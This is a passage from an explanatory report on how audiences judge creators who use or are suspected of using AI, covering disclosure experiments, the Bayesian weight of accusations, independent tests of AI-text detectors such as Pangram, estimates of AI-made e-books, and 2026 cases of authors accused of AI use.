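In *Better Late Than Early*, saying that the creator had modified the AI's suggestions reduced the penalty for early use. This can be consistent with Schilke and Reimann's finding that gentler wording didn't prevent a loss of trust. *Better Late Than Early* compared AI users with each other and measured perceived creativity, while Schilke and Reimann compared disclosure with silence and measured trust. A careful explanation could make a disclosure less damaging and still leave the creator worse off than someone who said nothing.

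### Hans Zimmer and the student

Participants in Schilke and Reimann's 2026 experiments judged strangers. A famous artist might do better, since audiences tend to give admired people the benefit of the doubt, or worse, since they expect more originality from them. Anand Benegal, Joel Carnevale and Lynne Vincent tested both possibilities in a study for the journal Academy of Management Discoveries.

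All participants heard the same short piece of music, supposedly from a forthcoming video game. Some read that the composer was Hans Zimmer, who has won Academy Awards for his film music, and others read that it was a first-year music student. Some in each group also read that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology", while the rest read nothing about AI.

Mentioning AI lowered both composers' reputations and made both seem less competent. FIU's *AI may boost productivity* (2026), a summary from Carnevale's university, describes the decline as substantial but gives no figures. The two declines may not have been equal, so fame could still have reduced the harm a little or increased it. Even if both composers lost the same amount, Zimmer would presumably remain more admired.

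Zimmer's fame did affect how participants divided the credit, since they assumed he had relied less on AI than the student had. Carnevale suggests that the backlash depends on how much people think the human contributed relative to the AI. The result counts somewhat against that idea, because participants still thought less of Zimmer for using AI. But the researchers didn't vary how much AI the composers had used, so they couldn't test the idea directly.

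Zimmer may also have been an unlucky choice. As FIU points out, he has said he would not use AI to compose. Participants who knew this may not have believed the description, or they may have thought him a hypocrite, which would make his loss larger than another famous composer's.

In a second experiment, participants read about an advertising employee with a strong reputation for creativity. In one version, the employee used AI for creative work, and in another, only for administrative tasks such as scheduling meetings. In a third, the employee avoided AI, believing that creativity should come from one's own thoughts and experiences. The fourth did not mention AI. Disclosing that the employee used AI for creative work harmed the employee's reputation, and participants were less keen to work with a colleague who relied on AI. Limiting AI to administrative tasks reduced the harm slightly.

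Saying "I do not use AI" worked no better than saying nothing. The simplest explanation is that people assume no AI was used until they hear otherwise, as suggested earlier for Li and colleagues' raters. But this employee already had an excellent reputation, which left little room for improvement. The employee also gave a reason that might sound like criticism of colleagues who use AI. A plain denial from an artist who is unknown or already suspected of using AI could have a different effect.

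### When it pays to keep quiet

The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* describes a choice creators face. They can disclose their AI use and risk a backlash, or stay silent and risk exposure, which does more harm. Which is better for their reputation depends on how likely exposure is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure costs a creator 5 points of trust and exposure costs 10. A creator who hides AI use and is never found out loses nothing. If p is the probability of exposure, then:

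expected loss from hiding = 10 × p

loss from disclosing = 5

A creator who hides AI use loses 10 × p points on average, where p is the chance of exposure, while one who discloses it loses 5. Hiding therefore leads to a smaller average loss when p is below 50%. At a 20% chance of exposure, for example, the average loss from hiding is 2 points. In general, the threshold for p is the loss from disclosure divided by the loss from exposure. If the loss from exposure were 20 points instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 25%. If the loss from disclosure were 2 points and the loss from exposure were still 10, it would fall to 20%.

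The calculation changes for someone who hides AI use repeatedly. Suppose each book has an independent 5% chance of exposure, and a single exposure permanently lowers trust in the author by 10 points. The chance of at least one exposure in n books is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes one half at the fourteenth book. If a single disclosure lowers trust by 5 points however many books follow, a prolific author has more reason to disclose than someone with one story in a magazine. But an author who is not exposed until the fourteenth book has had many years of undamaged trust.

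Trust is only one factor in deciding whether to disclose AI use. Many creators would disclose because they think honesty requires it, and contracts or prize rules oblige some to. A rule without enforcement may not help much, since honest creators will lose trust by following it while others ignore it. For this reason, Schilke and Reimann recommend combining any compulsory disclosure with strong enforcement.

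Nobody seems to have measured how often hidden AI use is exposed, which would be difficult because successful concealment leaves no record. Surveys do show that many creators don't disclose their AI use. *How Authors Are Thinking About AI*, a survey of 1,229 authors by the book promotion service BookBub, found that about 45% used generative AI and that 74% of those users did not tell readers. Roughly a third of all respondents therefore used AI without telling readers. *BookBub Survey Finds Indie Authors Divided on AI Use* (Holloway, 2025) reported the results in May 2025, and habits may have changed since.

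Many of these authors would not think they were hiding anything. Research was the most common use of AI, reported by 81% of users, and one author saw nothing to disclose because AI had helped only with research, schedules and ideas for social media posts. Another compared AI to a ghostwriter and wrote, "Honestly it's no one's business if I use AI." The 74% is therefore not the share of authors who pass off machine prose as their own. The sample is also unusual, since 69% of respondents only self-published and most wrote popular fiction. In the University of Cambridge survey of British novelists, a third used AI in their writing process, mainly for tasks such as looking up information.

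Fear of other people's opinions is also common. Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 125 creative professionals, most of them writers or visual artists. Seventy per cent mentioned trying to manage how their peers judged their AI use. One map artist didn't want their business associated with "the stigma that surrounds" AI. The participants were willing to discuss their work with an AI, so they may use AI more than other artists do. Carnevale also cites a 2025 workplace survey in which nearly half of employees hid their use of AI tools, often because they feared seeming incompetent or lazy.

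Creators who know they will have to disclose their use of AI may also put less of themselves into the work. In *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, participants made pictures with an AI image generator. When they expected the audience to learn about the AI, most left the creative work to the generator. The researchers found evidence that participants feared the audience wouldn't recognise their contribution. Audiences noticed the difference in the pictures whether or not they saw a label.

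If this happens outside the laboratory, audiences' prejudice against people who work with AI could become accurate. Those people would contribute less because they get little credit, and later audiences would then be correct in thinking they had contributed little. The calculation above leaves out this effect because it treats the work as finished before the creator decides what to say about it.

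### Creators who never used AI

People can lose trust in a creator over AI use that never happened. In a 2019 experiment that Joos and colleagues describe, people read real Airbnb profiles that the hosts had written themselves. They trusted hosts less when a label said that the host had used an AI writing assistant. Rae also used only human-written texts, and the people presented as their creators still lost a little standing. Neither experiment involved an accusation, but both show that believing a creator used AI is enough to lower that creator's standing.

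Trust can also fall when a work has no AI label. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes the "Replicant Effect", in which people who know they are looking at a mixture of human and AI work lose trust in the writing they suspect is AI-generated. Most online bookshops and art markets now contain such a mixture. In Kadoma and colleagues' experiments, participants gave freelancers much lower hiring scores when they suspected them of using AI, although the freelancers had written nothing with it.

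People who believe a false accusation of AI use think the creator used AI and didn't disclose it. Schilke and Reimann's larger penalty, for exposed AI use, is therefore probably the better guide to how much trust the creator could lose. With the invented numbers used above, believers would lower their trust by 10 points. If half the audience believed the accusation and the other half ignored it, the creator would lose 5 points on average, as much as someone who used AI and disclosed it.

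Artists also gain less from avoiding AI when people falsely suspect them of using it. The hit and false-alarm rates from the art test by Ha and colleagues roughly illustrate this. Suppose that every suspicion lowered trust in the artist by 10 points and that disclosing AI use still lowered it by 5. Online workers suspected 59% of the AI images, so hiding AI use from them would lower trust by 5.9 points on average.

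| Average loss of trust (illustrative) | Hides AI use | Discloses AI use | Uses no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience of online workers | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Audience of professional artists | 7.5 | 5.0 | 2.4 |

An artist who uses no AI does much better with a professional audience than one who hides their AI use. With an ordinary audience, the advantage is less than two points. Real losses would be much smaller, because these judges knew they were looking for AI and most buyers are not. But the comparison shows that the worse an audience is at telling human work from AI work, the less an artist's reputation depends on which they made. Unreliable suspicion therefore weakens the incentive to be honest, as well as harming the people suspected.

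Judging by the advertising experiment, artists may gain no protection from announcing in advance that they don't use AI. The experiment didn't test whether a denial helps after an accusation, but audiences have a reason to discount one, because someone guilty would deny it too.

There also seems to be no experiment that measures trust in a creator after people hear that the creator used AI and then learn that the accusation was false. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a prototype that shows whether images on social media involved AI. It acknowledges that the prototype doesn't adequately prevent or repair the harm from false alarms, and names false accusations and the recovery of reputations as subjects for future research.

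They also mention photojournalists who lost their jobs or had their archives withdrawn by agencies after altering pictures, for instance by removing an object or darkening smoke. These cases show how heavy the penalties can be in a profession that depends on trust, and an employer who relied on a mistaken detector could impose the same penalties on someone innocent.

An experiment on recovery would need at least three groups. The first would read about an author and hear no accusation, the second would hear one, and the third would hear one and then learn that the accuser had withdrawn it. The share of lost trust that the author regains is:

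recovery = (trust after withdrawal − trust after accusation) ÷ (trust without accusation − trust after accusation)

If the three groups gave invented average trust ratings of 5.5, 4.5 and 5.2, the author would recover 0.7 of the 1.0 point lost, or 70%. The researchers should ask again some weeks later, since people may remember the accusation and forget that it was withdrawn. They could also vary the reason for the withdrawal, because "the detector made a mistake" clears the author, while "we could not prove it" leaves room for doubt.

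Even if trust recovered fully in such an experiment, it would recover less in a public dispute, because everyone in the third group would hear about the withdrawal, whereas some of the public would hear only the accusation. If 1,000 people heard the accusation and 400 of them later learned that it was false, a 70% recovery among those 400 would restore only 28% of the trust the author had lost.

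## How much an accusation proves

Someone who accuses writers of using AI can be fairly good at recognising AI text and still be wrong most of the time. How much an accusation proves depends on the accuser's hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F), and on the base rate (b), the share of works in that setting that really are AI-made. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the three:

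P(AI | accused) = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

The left side is the probability that AI made a work, given that someone has accused its author. On the right, bH is the share of all works that are AI-made and draw an accusation, and (1 − b)F is the share that are human-made and draw one.

Suppose a reader judges 1,000 stories, 100 of them by AI, and labels 60% of the AI stories and 30% of the human ones as AI-written. The reader makes 60 correct accusations and 270 false ones, so only 18% of the accusations are right. If AI wrote 500 of the stories, the same reader would make 300 correct accusations and 150 false ones, so 67% would be right.

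A detector that catches 98% of AI-made stories and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones does much better. If 10% of the stories are AI-made, 92% of its accusations are right. If only 1% are AI-made, that share falls to about half.

| Base rate | Reader (H = 60%, F = 30%) | Detector (H = 98%, F = 1%) | Detector (H = 98%, F = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 18% | 92% | 99% |
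| 20% | 33% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 67% | 99% | 99.9% |

The false-alarm rate matters more here than the hit rate. At a base rate of 10%, 92% of the first detector's accusations are correct. Cutting its hit rate from 98% to 80% would lower that share only to 90%, but raising its false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% would lower it to 69%.

Where the base rate of AI authorship is zero, every accusation is wrong, however confident the accuser. Janelle Shane, a science blogger, published a book about AI in 2019, before any chatbot could have written it. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that when Shane tested excerpts in late 2022, a detector classified one as machine-written with 98.7% confidence.

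People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the chance that an accusation is false. The organiser of a romance book community made this mistake in *Scanning for Pangram errors*. Pangram, a detector popular with publishers, advertised a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, and the organiser took this to mean that a flagged text has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human. With a hit rate of 98%, that would be true only if about half of all the texts were AI-made. If 1% were AI-made, a flagged text would have a 1 in 100 chance of being human.

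Accuracy figures can also mislead. If 1% of stories are AI-made, a program that labels every story human is 99% accurate but detects none of the AI-made ones. *pangram is good* (2026), a favourable review, dismisses accuracy figures because they depend on the share of AI text, which nobody knows outside an artificial test.

### Many works and many accusers

Even a detector with a very low false-alarm rate will make mistakes if it checks enough works. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would flag about 8 of 7,800 human-written entries to a prize. At 1 in 10,000, it would flag about three entries every four years. If the organisers checked only a shortlist of 25 each year, even the 1-in-1,000 detector would flag a human-written story only about once in forty years.

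A single book can also face many judges. If 100 people read a human-written book and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly suspecting AI, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 1,000 readers, an accusation is almost certain, so one accusation against a widely read book is very weak evidence of AI authorship unless the accuser found something that other people can check.

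In practice, readers' errors are correlated, because readers look at the same text, share ideas about what AI writing looks like, and see each other's comments. A formulaic book can lead them all to the same mistake, as may have happened with the computer security guide that drew four accusations on Amazon. In the extreme case, all 100 readers would rely on the same misleading cue, which appears in 1% of human books. A human author's chance of being accused at all would then fall from 63% to 1%, but any author who was accused would be accused by all 100 readers.

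The number of accusers is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Two independent accusations from readers like the one above would raise the probability of AI authorship from 10% to 31%. If the second reader merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 18%, the same as after one accusation.

Running the same detector again on the same text adds almost no evidence. Different detectors can share errors too, because they may react to the same features of someone's style. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter interviewed by NPR, lost a possible job after a client reported that several detectors had flagged a sample she says she wrote entirely herself. The client told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit.

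### What tests of detectors have found

Detectors work in different ways. According to the research group Epoch AI, GPTZero measures how predictable a text's wording is and whether that varies from one part to another. Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers, programs trained on many examples of human and AI writing.

Jabarian and Imas (2025) reported the first large independent test of the current commercial detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. The two economists, who declared no financial ties to the companies, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and novels, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each.

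Three later tests also checked human-written text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles. Epoch AI used 495 passages by 99 established authors, all from before 2022. Desai and colleagues used 9,687 English documents, but their test was not fully independent because one of them, Bradley Emi, works at Pangram.

| Share of human texts flagged as AI | Texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
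|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Jabarian and Imas's figures use a cutoff of 0.5 on each detector's 0-to-1 scale. At the same cutoff, a free detector built to recognize the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model, flagged 95% of the human-written passages. Knowing that an AI detector flagged a text therefore means very little without knowing which detector it was.

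A detector that makes no errors in a test may still have an error rate above zero. As a rough rule, if a test of n texts finds no errors, the true rate could be as high as 3/n. By this rule, Pangram's error rate could be as high as 1 in 660 based on Jabarian and Imas's test, and 1 in 3,200 based on the test by Desai and colleagues. The rule assumes that the texts are independent. Epoch AI took five passages from each author, so its 495 passages provide somewhat less evidence than 495 independent ones would.

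Pangram also missed few AI passages. It missed 1.3% to 2.7% of them in Jabarian and Imas's test, depending on the model that wrote them, and none of the 297 that Epoch AI produced with simple requests. Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4 at the 0.5 cutoff, though it did far better with cutoffs chosen to suit each kind of text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and also ranked Pangram first, with GPTZero second. It found that Originality.ai leaned towards calling text AI.

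Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution first decide how many false alarms it can accept, then adjust the detector's cutoff to stay below that limit. Pangram was the only detector that met a limit of 0.5% without missing much more AI text. For a prize with 7,800 human entries, that limit would still allow 39 false alarms.

### What Pangram claims

Pangram's own figures are harder to interpret. Its *AI Detector* page advertises "99.9%+ Accuracy", which has the weakness of all accuracy figures. The company has also claimed false-alarm rates of 1 in 10,000 and, for version 4, 1 in 24,000, according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*. But its published evaluation of version 3.3, released in May 2026, gives 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. These rates come from different versions and different collections of text, so they shouldn't be expected to match, but they show that a detector has no single false-alarm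 rate that holds everywhere.

In one company test, Pangram 4 flagged none of 25,996 student essays. Its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1 in 8,700, by the rule above. The company would need to test about 72,000 human texts without a mistake to show by the same rule that the rate is no higher than 1 in 24,000.

In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) distrusts the perfect score. She explains that perfect results usually make researchers suspect a faulty test, such as one that uses texts from the program's training data. She also criticises the company for publishing posts that report only misses or only false alarms, since a program can bring either to zero by giving every text the same label.

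Her second objection is fair to each post but weaker against the evidence as a whole, because the independent tests measured both errors at once. The training objection is harder to answer, because most of the human texts in those tests were publicly available and Pangram could have trained on some of them. The best evidence against it is in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Such essays are normally private, so neither detector is likely to have been trained on them, yet both very rarely labelled them "AI".

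Another limitation of all these tests is that they use old texts, chosen because researchers can be sure that no chatbot wrote them. People writing in 2026 have read a great deal of AI text, and some may have picked up its habits, as the spread of "rather than" in research papers might suggest. A detector that never flags a writer from 2015 might flag someone who has picked up those habits.

### Fiction, short passages and unfamiliar English

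The evidence on fiction is favourable to Pangram but fairly thin. Half of Jabarian and Imas's human passages came from novels published before 2000, and Pangram flagged none of them. Those novels came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly very old books, and some excerpts had no full stops. Epoch AI's 165 passages of short fiction are closer to what a magazine receives today. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 16, or about 10%. If a tenth of a magazine's submissions were AI-made, nearly half the stories flagged by a detector with that false-alarm rate would be human-written, even if it caught every AI story.

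Pangram was less reliable on an unusual set of stories that people had written in their own words from an AI model's ideas. It classified 96% of them correctly, compared with 100% of stories whose ideas and prose both came from people. The set seems to have contained about fifty stories, so the difference is about two stories. Amazon's definition  treats such stories as human-written, so flagging any of them as AI-written was a mistake.

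Short passages give a detector less text to analyze, and Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told NPR that Pangram is most likely to err on them. In a separate analysis of about 160 passages of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's false-alarm rate was zero for news and blogs, 1.9% for Amazon reviews and 2.5% for restaurant reviews. These errors appeared when the researchers lowered the cutoff to get the best balance of misses and false alarms. At the 0.5 cutoff, Pangram flagged no human passage of any length.

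In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) writes that someone accused him of using AI for a section of about 300 words in an older essay. Pangram rated that section 100% AI with high confidence, then rated the entire 5,000-word essay, including the section, 100% human with high confidence. Readers have only deBoer's word that no AI was involved, but at least one of the verdicts must be wrong either way.

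DeBoer's accuser had singled out that section, and selecting a passage this way can raise the chance of a false alarm. An essay of 5,000 words contains about sixteen passages of 300 words. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, someone who tried them all would have a 15% chance of finding at least one. False-alarm rates are measured on texts that researchers chose without regard to the result, so they don't apply to the most suspicious passage an accuser can find.

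The fear that detectors are biased against people who write in a second language goes back to 2023, when detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the English-test essays mentioned earlier. Many detectors at the time measured how predictable a text was, and learners tend to use common words in common combinations. The finding applies to programs that few publishers would use today, but it still hurts the reputation of detectors.

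More recent results are much better. Pangram tested 25,996 student essays, including some by pupils who were learning English, and flagged none. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, reports that the blogger Cremieux used Pangram to test 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* published before 2024. An article in that magazine had argued that detectors penalise African writers for their careful, grammatical English. If so, Pangram should have flagged some of the older articles, but it flagged none. The share of articles it flagged then rose in 2024 and much more in the two years after.

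This is good evidence against a large bias, but by the rule of three, the true error rate for those articles could still be as high as 2%. Neither test used fiction, so a prize for Caribbean or African short stories would need a test on stories from those regions, ideally unpublished ones from before 2022.

Desai and colleagues left all non-English documents out of their false-alarm test because they suspected that machine translation had produced some of them. If an author writes a novel in Portuguese and has AI translate it, a flag on the English version would correctly identify the sentences as AI-generated but could mislead readers about who invented the story. Amazon's rules count such a translation as AI-generated.

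### What "78% AI" means

A score of "78% AI" looks like a probability, but for Pangram it usually describes how much of the text the program flagged. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, explain how they scored whole novels with it. Pangram divides a text into short stretches, called windows, and labels each one. The score is:

score = 100 × (windows not labelled "Human Written") ÷ (all windows)

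A book with 100 windows scores 78% if Pangram labels 22 of them human. The score doesn't mean that there is a 78% chance that AI wrote the book, or that the author did 22% of the work. The author may have supplied the whole plot, or AI may have supplied it along with the flagged sentences.

A person may have written the 78 windows with AI's help, which Pangram labels "AI-assisted". Chakrabarty and colleagues count AI-assisted windows in full toward a book's AI score, while Desai and colleagues count them as half. If all 78 windows had that label, the book would score 78% by the first method and 39% by the second. With a cutoff of 50%, the first team would classify the book as AI-written and the second would classify it as human-written.

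Other detectors report something like a probability or a level of confidence, but these numbers can be misleading too. In Jabarian and Imas's test, the cutoff that best separated human from AI text varied widely with the kind of writing. For Pangram, it was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that a text is equally likely to be human or AI, and the same score from two companies may mean different things.

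Light editing causes the most difficulty. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 before and after light AI edits. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals. After the edits, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. These flags are wrong if the accusation is that AI wrote the abstract, but right if it is that the author used AI at all. An author who admits to having a chatbot tidy the prose may therefore be telling the truth, even if a detector gives the text a very high score.

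Partial verdicts also deserve more caution than clear ones. In the study of admissions essays, counting "mixed" results as AI use greatly raised Pangram's false-alarm rate. Counting both mixed results and lower-confidence verdicts raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold.

### How much AI text is on sale

Bayes' rule also requires a base rate, which researchers have now estimated for books. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, ran Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 e-books from Amazon. The share with detected AI text was close to zero for books from 2020 to 2022. It rose to 30% in 2023 and 45% in 2024, and passed 60% during 2025.

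Two checks in these results support using a detector to estimate the base rate, which could otherwise be circular. First, the sample included 9,923 books from 2020 to 2022, where frequent false alarms would have shown up. Second, the number of new e-books grew from about 100,000 a month to over 300,000 by late 2025. If AI accounts for all of that growth, it wrote about two thirds of the new books, which is close to what Pangram detected.

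Chakrabarty and colleagues found lower figures in 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran Pangram on the full text, and it flagged more than a quarter of the windows in 20% of the novels, some windows in another 17%, and none in 63%. They left out books with practically no sales, which probably explains much of the difference, since AI books tend to sell poorly. Reimers and Waldfogel also included non-fiction, where AI was especially common in travel and computing.

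The middle group is the least certain. Suppose a human-written novel has 200 windows and each has an independent 0.04% chance of a false alarm. A single false alarm would move the book out of the group with no AI text, and the chance of at least one is about 8%. Random errors could hardly push the book past 25%, which would take more than fifty false alarms. Only a writer whose style regularly triggered false alarms would be at risk of that.

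The right base rate also depends on how someone came across the book. The novels with substantial AI text made up 20% of titles but 12% of sales, and only 10% of the best-selling 5% of titles.

| How the reader found the book | Base rate | Chance that the reader's accusation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Among the best-selling 5% of these novels | 10% | 18% |
| In proportion to sales of these novels | 12% | 21% |
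| At random from these novels | 20% | 33% |
| At random from Amazon's new e-books, late 2025 | 60% | 75% |

The last column uses the same reader as before, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. None of these base rates applies to a literary prize, whose entrants have different habits and reasons for writing. An editor who knows that an author has published similar prose since 2010 should start from a much lower probability of AI authorship than one who knows nothing about the author.

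### Acting on a detector's verdict

Critics of WIRED's September 2026 investigation of the AI detector Pangram said that it identified no specific errors by the detector. They have a point, because a claim that a detector often labels human writing as AI-generated should include examples. But errors are very hard to demonstrate in recent texts, since authors usually can't prove that they didn't use AI. The lack of proven errors could therefore mean that errors are rare or only that they are hard to prove. The tests on old texts are better evidence, and they favour Pangram.

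Bender's wider concern is that publishers use such software to make prejudice look objective, while Black authors have to meet impossible standards of proof. This could happen even if the detector worked equally well for everyone. If suspicious readers mainly check Black authors' stories, those authors will receive most of the false alarms.

The Authors Guild said in May that detectors create an atmosphere "reminiscent of witch hunts". It also acknowledged that undetected AI work can make readers lose trust in authors and publishers. Without detectors, readers would still make accusations, but they would rely on their own judgment, and their false-alarm rates in most experiments are many times higher than Pangram's.

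How much a flag from Pangram proves depends on which test is used to estimate its false-alarm rate. With the 97% hit rate that Desai and colleagues found, and the highest false-alarm rate consistent with their results, a flag would be right 97% of the time even if only 1% of texts were AI-made. Epoch AI's test on 165 passages of modern fiction is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 1.8%. At that rate, a flag would be right only 35% of the time if 1% of stories were AI-made, and 86% of the time if 10% were. The true figures are probably much better, but only a larger test on recent fiction could show this.

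The probability that justifies acting also depends on the harm a mistake would do. If a false accusation is k times as bad as letting an AI-made work through, an editor should accuse only when:

P(AI | accused) > k / (k + 1)

An editor who considers a false public accusation 99 times as bad as missing a true one would need to be more than 99% sure before making it. Quietly declining a story does less harm, so the editor could do that on weaker evidence. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR, "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." He doesn't screen submissions with detectors but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results.

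## Accused creators and the evidence they offer

In 2026, five authors faced public suspicions that AI had written or shaped their work. Four lost a publisher, an agent or a deal, and the fifth won an international prize. None of these disputes seems to have produced public proof of which sentences, if any, came from AI, so none of the suspicions can be counted as confirmed or disproved.

| Author and work | Who raised the suspicion, and why | What the author answered | Who decided, and how | What was established |
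|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia Ballard, *Shy Girl* | Readers, because of the prose | She did not use AI, but someone who edited the book did | Hachette dropped the novel | Neither the amount of AI nor who used it |
| Jamir Nazir, "The Serpent in the Grove" | Readers, because of the prose and a detector's result | He took part in a review of drafts and notes | The Commonwealth Foundation cleared the story | That the foundation was satisfied |
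| Jerry Falade, a crime novel | A public controversy followed the sale | The book was his, and he had dated drafts and messages | His agents withdrew it | Nothing about the text |
| Thélyson Orélien, *C'était ça ou mourir* | An anonymous account, because of a detector's result | He wrote it himself, and used AI only for research | His publisher broke with him | Some AI use, by his own admission |
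| Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, *Wild Horse Country* | A publisher, because of a detector's result | She wrote it herself, and had eleven drafts | Her agent dropped her | That a detector flagged the text |

### Deals that ended on a suspicion

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* before Hachette, one of the world's largest publishers, took it on. Readers on Goodreads and YouTube said the prose looked AI-generated, and in March 2026 Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one. Ballard told the New York Times that she had not used AI, but that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had. Her account, even if true, doesn't establish how much of the text came from AI.

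Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at a university in Dallas, lost a two-book deal reported at $2.4 million. According to SmarterArticles' blog essay *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), fourteen publishers bid for his first crime novel, and Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, won. His agents at Europa Content withdrew the manuscript about a fortnight later, on 29 July.

The agent Marc Gerald said that the agency had asked Falade about AI while submitting the book and could no longer substantiate his answers. The agency also indicated that parts of Falade's account had changed. Falade replied that the story, characters, structure and voice were all his, and cited time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book as evidence.

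SmarterArticles points out that nobody involved said a machine had written the novel, and concludes that it "failed to be provable". That is a fair judgment of the text, but an author's changed account is a reason for doubt whatever the text is like. The change may still be innocent, since someone who first says "no AI" may later remember using a grammar tool. The essay also gives a commercial reason for caution. American copyright law does not protect machine-generated material without enough human authorship, so a publisher could pay millions for a book that others may be free to copy in part.

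The fastest decision concerned Kathryn O'Connor Mertens. In November, her agent, Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates, was offering her first novel, a love story set at a sanctuary for wild horses, to publishers in several countries. According to O'Keefe's letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reposted on Substack, O'Keefe learned at nine one morning that a British publisher had run the manuscript through Pangram and received a worrying result. By the time she wrote the letter, apparently the same day, she had dropped Mertens and suspended every deal, and she promised to undo those already agreed. *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, a company that sells writing software, reports that these included a two-book sale to the German publisher Ullstein.

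O'Keefe had asked Mertens about AI before signing her, and the agency's contract forbids its use beyond background research. She had also run portions of the novel through detectors from Grammarly and Winston AI, and both classified them as human-written. When the Pangram result arrived, Mertens supplied eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plotting plans. She says she used Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting, but denies that a language model wrote any of her prose. She has since repeated the denial publicly, as The Bookseller reported in *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026), and is taking legal advice, according to Entangled Text.

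The three detectors' results do not necessarily contradict each other, because O'Keefe had checked only portions of the book. Pangram has the best record in independent tests, so she had some reason to take its result more seriously. But she gives no percentage in her letter and does not say which passages Pangram flagged, and even light AI editing can trigger a flag. Readers cannot tell from the letter alone whether a chatbot wrote whole chapters, AI polished a few sentences, or the result was a mistake.

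### Thélyson Orélien's working files

Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien wrote *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die"), a bestselling French-language novel about migration. It was on the long list for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, when a pseudonymous account on X posted a Pangram result that rated it 100% AI-generated. Entangled Text's *Prize-winning French novelist dropped from Goncourt list* (2026) reports that the novel was off the list by 29 September. Orélien said he had drafted the book in 2019. His publishers disputed the accusation and later reported evidence in his defence.

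A draft proven to date from 2019 would have been about the best evidence an author could offer, because no chatbot could have written a novel then. It would not have ruled out that AI revised the book later.

In mid-October, Orélien again denied using AI but admitted "mistakes" over plagiarism, as Rivet reported in *Top-selling novelist denies AI use, admits plagiarism 'mistakes'* (2026). Plagiarism is a separate offence and not direct evidence of AI use, though it gave people a reason to trust him less. A few days later he had stopped compiling evidence that he had not used AI, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026), and his Quebec publisher, Éditions du Boréal, confirmed this.

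Boréal broke with him on 21 October. In a statement quoted in La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026), Boréal cited new information, confirmed in the previous few days, that he had used AI in "the writing process", although he had repeatedly assured the company that he had not. Boréal will not reprint the novel or publish any more of his books. According to Fabris's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman* (2026), the publisher had found traces of AI in the metadata of the novel's working files. Metadata is information stored with a file about its history, such as when someone created it and with what software.

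This is better evidence than a detector's score because it doesn't depend on how a human or a machine usually writes. But metadata showing that a document passed through an AI tool may not show what the tool did to it. On the day of the break, Orélien admitted using AI for "research" (Bossa, *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches*, 2026). A day later, he still said he had written the book himself (RTL, *Le livre a été écrit par moi*, 2026).

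Both statements could be true, since "the writing process" can include research. Whether AI wrote any of the prose remains in dispute. Orélien's German publisher, Rowohlt, cancelled an edition planned for spring 2027, citing undisclosed use of generative AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

### The prize that kept its winner

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, stood by its winners after a detector flagged Jamir Nazir's winning story and Granta asked Claude about it. The foundation investigated in a different way, described in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026). Over about a month, its staff talked at length with all the regional winners about how they had written their stories, examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. The foundation was then "satisfied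 that AI was not used to write the winning stories".

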